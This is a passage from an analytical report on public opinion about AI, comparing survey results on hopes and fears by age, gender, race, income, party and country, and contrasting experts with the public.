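| White | 46% | −12 | −28 | 16 |
| Hispanic | 49% | −3 | −18 | 15 |
| Black | 49% | −6 | −20 | 14 |
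| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | +21 | +6 | 15 |
| Republicans and leaners | 49% | −4 | −18 | 14 |
| Democrats and leaners | 50% | −12 | −29 | 17 |

People in every group expect better outcomes from AI for themselves than for society, including Asian adults, the only group with a positive score for society. Any explanation of this gap therefore has to apply to both hopeful and fearful groups. The gap is smallest among people aged 65 and over, 29% of whom were unsure how AI would affect them personally.

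Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, though people in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up. The under-30s also have the lowest scores of any age group and stand out for expecting harm. Among them, 37% expected AI to be bad for them personally, compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups, and 48% expected it to be bad for society. But the share expecting AI to be good for them was lowest among the over-65s, at 17%, compared with 20% of the under-30s. The under-30s' score for themselves is almost the same as that of women or people on lower incomes, and the six-point gap between it and the over-65s' score is within the margin of error.

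Upper-income adults use chatbots exactly as much as the under-30s do, yet their score for themselves is 27 points higher. People with well-paid jobs and savings may see a chatbot as a useful assistant, while people looking for a first job may see it as a competitor. Kieslich and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which the groups most likely to benefit from AI (men, the young, the better educated and people on higher incomes) were also the most positive about it. Pew's figures still show this pattern for income and gender, but no longer for age.

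The gap between men and women is 18 points on both questions. Hope accounts for more of it than fear does, since 29% of men and 17% of women expected AI to be good for them, while 27% of men and 33% of women expected it to be bad. Two years earlier, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap has since closed, but men are still more likely to use a chatbot daily (27% against 20%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%).

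Women do most of the clerical work that is heavily exposed to AI and have heard less about AI than men, which could explain some of their pessimism. Neither factor can be the whole explanation, because Pew found similar differences between teenage boys and girls, who mostly don't have office jobs, and between male and female AI experts, who know a great deal about AI.

Views of regulation depend partly on who is in office. In 2024, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, with a Republican president, that had fallen to 61%, while the share among Democrats had risen by 20 points to 74%. Democrats are also now more likely than Republicans to distrust AI companies (65% against 53%), though the parties didn't differ on this two years earlier. Some of the party difference in expectations may therefore reflect who is running the country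 rather than anything about AI.

### Why young Americans have grown gloomier

Until 2024, adults under 30 were clearly the least worried age group. McClain and Park tracked answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement from 2021 to June 2026, and Gallup has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. The table shows how the answers changed.

| Year | Ages 18–29: more concerned (Pew) | Ages 18–29: more excited (Pew) | Ages 50–64: more concerned (Pew) | Ages 18–29: more harm than good (Gallup) |
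|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 59% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 56% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 52% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 47% | 47% |

The average for all adults has been steady since 2023, but the figure rose 13 points among the youngest and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

Some of the change between 2021 and 2026 comes from turnover in the under-30 group. About a twelfth of the group turns 30 each year, and new 18-year-olds take their place. Even if everyone who left thought well of AI and everyone who joined thought it harmful, the share seeing more harm would rise by only about eight points a year. Gallup recorded a rise of 11 points between 2025 and 2026, so unless sampling error explains the difference, some young people must have changed their minds.

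McClain and Park point to jobs. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share who expect AI to create jobs on balance fell from 14% to 5% in one year. Fear for jobs is a natural explanation, since the employment data most strongly support fears about young workers.

Yet young people have only caught up with their elders on this question. In June 2026, 74% of people aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 also expected fewer jobs. In the 50-to-64 group, that share had risen by three points since 2024, while general concern about AI had fallen by nine points. So expecting job losses doesn't necessarily make people more worried about AI. Their worry may depend on whose jobs they have in mind. A 60-year-old who expects fewer jobs in 2046 will probably be retired by then, but a 22-year-old will be in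 mid-career.

The share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. This distrust could be a cause of their pessimism or another expression of it. For example, automated rejections from 50 employers might lead a young woman to distrust companies, fear for her career and call AI harmful.

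Young people's expectations may also depend on how they think chatbots affect their own minds. A quarter of under-30s told Pew that chatbots help their creativity, and almost as many (20%) said chatbots hurt it. In older groups, those who saw help clearly outnumbered those who saw harm. Students may notice the harm sooner because they lose practice when a chatbot does their assignments.

Young people's unease about AI may also reflect a broader discontent with technology. According to Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), younger people are more nervous and less excited about AI than older people, and more likely to agree that technology is destroying the world. Ipsos mentions that American graduates jeered commencement speakers who praised AI. If young people have turned against technology in general, chatbots and entry-level jobs explain only part of their discontent. Pollsters could test this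 by asking the same people about social media or robots.

Young people elsewhere don't necessarily share this mood. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, found more concern among older adults, women, people with less education and people who used the internet less. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew 1,864 responses in March from young people in more than 65 countries, with Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal and Nigeria among the best represented. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning, according to the South African news site Stuff. The sample was not random, and young people who can answer a survey about AI probably have better access to it than most. Still, students whose schools have no mathematics teacher may see more value than others do in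 a chatbot that explains algebra.

### Race and discrimination in the 106 stories

Kieslich and colleagues also tested whether the stories varied with their writers' characteristics. They used regression, which estimates how each characteristic is related to an outcome while holding the others constant. White writers were more likely than non-White writers to describe an undesirable impact, with an odds ratio of 2.69. If half of non-White writers described one, that ratio would mean that about 73% of otherwise similar White writers did.

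The estimated difference looks large but is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 6.87. In the same example, the share of White writers describing harm could be anywhere from 52% to 87%, and the low end is hardly different from the share among non-White writers.

Another problem is that the researchers tested 18 coefficients. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If there were no real differences and the 18 tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The interval for race implies a p-value of about .03, which is below the usual threshold of .05 but above the threshold of roughly .003 that a common correction for 18 tests would require.

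The model as a whole was not significant either (p = .43). If none of the characteristics were related to the stories, a model would still fit at least this well 43% of the time. Although the result for race looks like a finding on its own, the whole model gives little reason to think that the writers' backgrounds mattered. But 106 stories are too few to rule out quite large differences, so the result doesn't show that race is irrelevant.

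In Pew's survey, which is large enough to give a better idea, 43% of White adults expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 36% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 24% of Asian adults. All three differences from White adults exceed the margin of error, and Pew reports that its findings on race hold after accounting for gender, age, income and education. So White Americans seem somewhat more pessimistic, as the regression suggested.

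Black adults were less pessimistic than White adults but no more hopeful. The same share of each group (15%) expected AI to be good for society, and Black adults expected harm less often mainly because more of them were unsure (18% against 12%). Asian adults were more hopeful. The regression grouped Black and Asian adults together as non-White, which would hide such differences even in a much larger sample. Pew's results support the direction of the finding but not its size, because Pew asked what people expect of AI, whereas Kieslich and colleagues counted what people put into a story about a chatbot.

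The regressions also included experience of discrimination, based on how often the writers said other people treat them with less respect. Any link between those answers and the stories needs the same caution. Race and discrimination are likely to overlap, and with so few writers a regression can't reliably separate the two. Pew's breakdowns don't cover discrimination, so there is no comparable large sample to check the result against. The subject deserves a survey of several thousand people that covers both hopes and fears, because someone turned down for a flat because of her name might fear that a chatbot will treat her the same way, or hope that it will be fairer than the landlord.

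### Does using AI make people more hopeful?

People who use AI are more positive about it. In a survey that Ipsos conducted for Google, 86% of people who used AI "a lot" were excited about its possibilities rather than concerned, compared with 69% of all users and 29% of people who didn't use it. Google sells AI and has an interest in this result, and the question seems to have offered no middle answer. But other surveys show a similar pattern. Among Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, the net score for themselves was −2, compared with −14 among those who had heard a little.

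One explanation is that using chatbots makes people more hopeful. Someone who expects nonsense from a chatbot may try one, find that it helps with their tax return and change their mind. In a 2025 survey by the University of South Carolina, 80% of users said AI tools made them more productive, up 20 points from a year earlier.

It is equally possible that hopeful people are more willing to use AI. The same survey found that lack of trust was the main reason people avoided ChatGPT. If distrustful people stay away, users will look more hopeful than non-users even if using a chatbot has never changed anyone's mind. A third factor, such as income, could also explain both use and hope. People with higher incomes are more likely to have office jobs where a chatbot is useful, and may also have more reason to feel secure.

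Trends over time give a rough check on whether using chatbots reduces concern. In Google's survey, 71% of non-users were concerned, compared with 31% of users. If use caused all of that 40-point difference, the 16-point rise in American chatbot use between August 2024 and February 2026 should have reduced national concern by about six points (16% of 40). Pew recorded national concern at 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026. Google's survey was international and worded differently, and bad news about AI may have offset the effect of use. Still, these trends don't suggest that Americans are growing comfortable with AI by using it, and the under-30s became more worried while using chatbots more than any other age group.

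Use may also create particular fears, since Makridis found more fear of job loss among employees who used AI often.

Asking people whether they use AI "daily" hides some of these differences. When Gallup tested its international questions, Lau and Nugroho found that people who used AI several times a day felt very differently about it from those who used it once a day, so the final questionnaire separated the two groups.

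To find out whether using chatbots changes what people expect from AI, researchers would have to follow the same people as they start using them, or choose at random who gets one. A trial could give half of a group of non-users a free subscription and some training, then ask everyone about their expectations six months later. Random selection would make the two halves similar at the start, so any later difference in expectations would probably be due to chatbot use.

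### Gallup's study of 37 countries

The most recent international evidence comes from the first results of Gallup's World Poll. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). These results do not yet include India, Australia or Malaysia.

In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Curiosity was by far the most common feeling. People could report several feelings at once, so many people may be worried even in a country where positive feelings were more common.

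People elsewhere also seem to expect AI to do more good for them than for their society. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country.

Gault reports that people who used AI more often generally trusted it more, felt better about it and were more likely to expect it to improve the future. Singapore had the largest share of daily users (46%), and more than 80% of Singaporeans who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. In China, 35% used AI every day and most people expected it to benefit the country. (Gault also gives 43% as the median share of daily users across all the countries. That is hard to reconcile with Begeek's figures and may really be the share who had ever used AI.)

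Several rich Western countries don't fit the pattern. In the United States, 74% of people said AI makes them worried, as did 68% of daily users. Only 36% of Americans thought AI would mostly help the country. In Canada, 29% of people used AI daily, and more than half of them had fears about it. Among Canadians who had heard of AI, 64% were worried. The Netherlands, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry.

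Trust is separate from both hope and worry, since a person can expect AI to make life better and still check everything a chatbot tells her. A median of only 36% of people said they had a lot of trust in AI's answers, and even among daily users in the United States the figure was 45%.

### How a link can reverse between countries

Users worry less than other people, yet people in some countries with many users worry more. A hypothetical example with two countries of 100 people each shows how both can be true.

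| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 60, of whom 30 worry (50%) | 20, of whom 4 worry (20%) |
| Everyone else | 40, of whom 30 worry (75%) | 80, of whom 32 worry (40%) |
| Whole country | 60 of 100 worry | 36 of 100 worry |

In each country, daily users are less worried than everyone else. Country A has three times as many daily users, yet its people are much more worried overall because they are more worried whether or not they use AI. Something other than AI use must explain this, such as the news or the job market. A researcher who compared only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that using AI makes people worry.

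The example also shows why the cause matters for the future. Suppose that 40 more people in country B start using AI every day. If use itself lowers the chance of worrying from 40% to 20%, the number of worried people will fall from 36 to 28. But if calm people were quicker to adopt AI, and nobody changes their mind, 36 people will still be worried. If the newcomers are typical of those who had held back, 16 of them will be worried, and the share of daily users who are worried will rise from 20% to 33%.

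Gallup can't yet tell whether experience with AI makes people comfortable with it or whether comfortable people are quicker to use it. Its senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality was "the biggest unanswered question". A single survey would look the same in both cases. Repeating it as use spreads would help, particularly if Gallup could interview some of the same people again.

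### Why richer countries might worry more

Other surveys also find more pessimism in rich countries. Using data from an earlier Ipsos survey, Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that every country with a price-adjusted GDP per head below about $36,000 (roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile) expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich ones, including the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway. A Pew survey of 37 countries, described in Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), found that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

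Wealth alone can't explain this, because Singapore is both rich and optimistic. Israel's results in Gallup's study also resembled China's more than Canada's. Two of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed were Egypt and Palestine, which casts doubt on Diego-Rosell's suggestion that worry about AI was uniquely Western. Gallup also had no results yet for Germany or France.

He also suggested that people in those three countries may be more worried about AI because they already live with a lot of worry and stress. This is plausible for Palestine, where people are living through a war. Gallup could test the explanation because its World Poll also asks people whether they felt worried the day before. If Americans who hadn't felt worried that day were nearly as worried about AI as those who had, general mood would not explain much.

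People in rich countries may also have more to lose. A larger share of them do office work that a chatbot can take over, and many already have a doctor and a good school. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, people may compare a chatbot's advice with no advice at all. This would explain why the young people in Restless Development's survey hoped so much for better education. This explanation fits Singapore less well, since it has plenty of office jobs and excellent schools.

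Some of the difference may come from who the surveys question. Gallup asks only people who have heard of AI what they think of it. In the median country, that was 81% of the population. Where fewer people have heard of AI, those who have are likely to be younger, better educated and better connected. Online surveys have a similar problem in countries where many people are offline. Poorer countries could therefore look more optimistic than they are, but this would not explain the worry in a rich country such as the Netherlands.

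Expecting a large effect is also different from expecting a good one. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore among the world's most optimistic countries, and reports that more than 80% of people there expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. A clerk who expects to lose her job to AI could also agree that it will change her life profoundly.

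People in the rest of the world also worry about AI. Across the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to cause job losses than growth. In a June 2026 poll of 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Vietnam, AI ranked as a greater concern than immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Many people seem to welcome AI in their daily lives but fear its effect on employment.

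### Lay people and specialists

AI experts differ from the American public more than any of these American groups differ from one another. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Demographics can't explain much of the gap between AI experts and the public. Experts are disproportionately men with high incomes, who tend to be more hopeful, but in Pew's 2026 survey only 22% of men, 23% of upper-income adults and 30% of Asian adults expected AI to be good for society. These figures are all far below the experts' 56%, though the wording and the year were slightly different. Experts must be more hopeful because of what they know, because they chose to work on AI, or both.

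In Elon University's comparison, the public was more pessimistic than the experts about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Specialists may find AI especially useful for these activities. A scientist with 20 years of training who uses a chatbot to explore new ideas has a very different experience from a pupil who uses one to avoid coming up with ideas.

In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that 91% of its staff who responded to an August survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults polled the same month. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about how fast it will improve.

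This gap differs from the one Pew found, because Anthropic asked what AI will be able to do, while Pew asked whether its effects will be good. Someone who accepted the staff's forecast of rapid progress could become more worried, since a program that can make a Nobel-level discovery can presumably also do a good deal of office work. Begeek mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of massive job losses.

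The staff are better placed than the public to judge technical progress over the next few years, because they work with models before release and can measure how fast those models are improving. Most lay people can judge only by the tools they have tried and what they have heard. In Gallup's 2026 survey, Americans still thought AI performed worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, including driving a car and giving medical advice, although fewer thought so than before. A specialist can test such beliefs against accident records or diagnoses, but few members of the public have the time or training to do so.

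The staff's forecast still calls for some caution, because people who expect AI to achieve great things are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and many employees will profit if investors share that expectation. This is a reason to compare their forecast with those of specialists who have less at stake, though it doesn't mean the staff are wrong.

Lay people know more than AI researchers about the circumstances in which they will use the technology. A care worker knows whether her employer would use the time saved by a chatbot to let her sit longer with patients or to assign her more patients. A father knows whether his son tries a problem before asking a chatbot for help. An AI researcher can estimate how well a chatbot will write a care plan or explain an equation, but whether patients and pupils benefit also depends on decisions made by care homes and families.

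Whether AI's effects will be good overall depends partly on values. An expert and a cashier might both expect AI to produce new medicines and eliminate a million jobs, but disagree about whether the medicines outweigh the lost jobs. The expert may know more about the medicines, but has no special authority on how much the job losses should matter.
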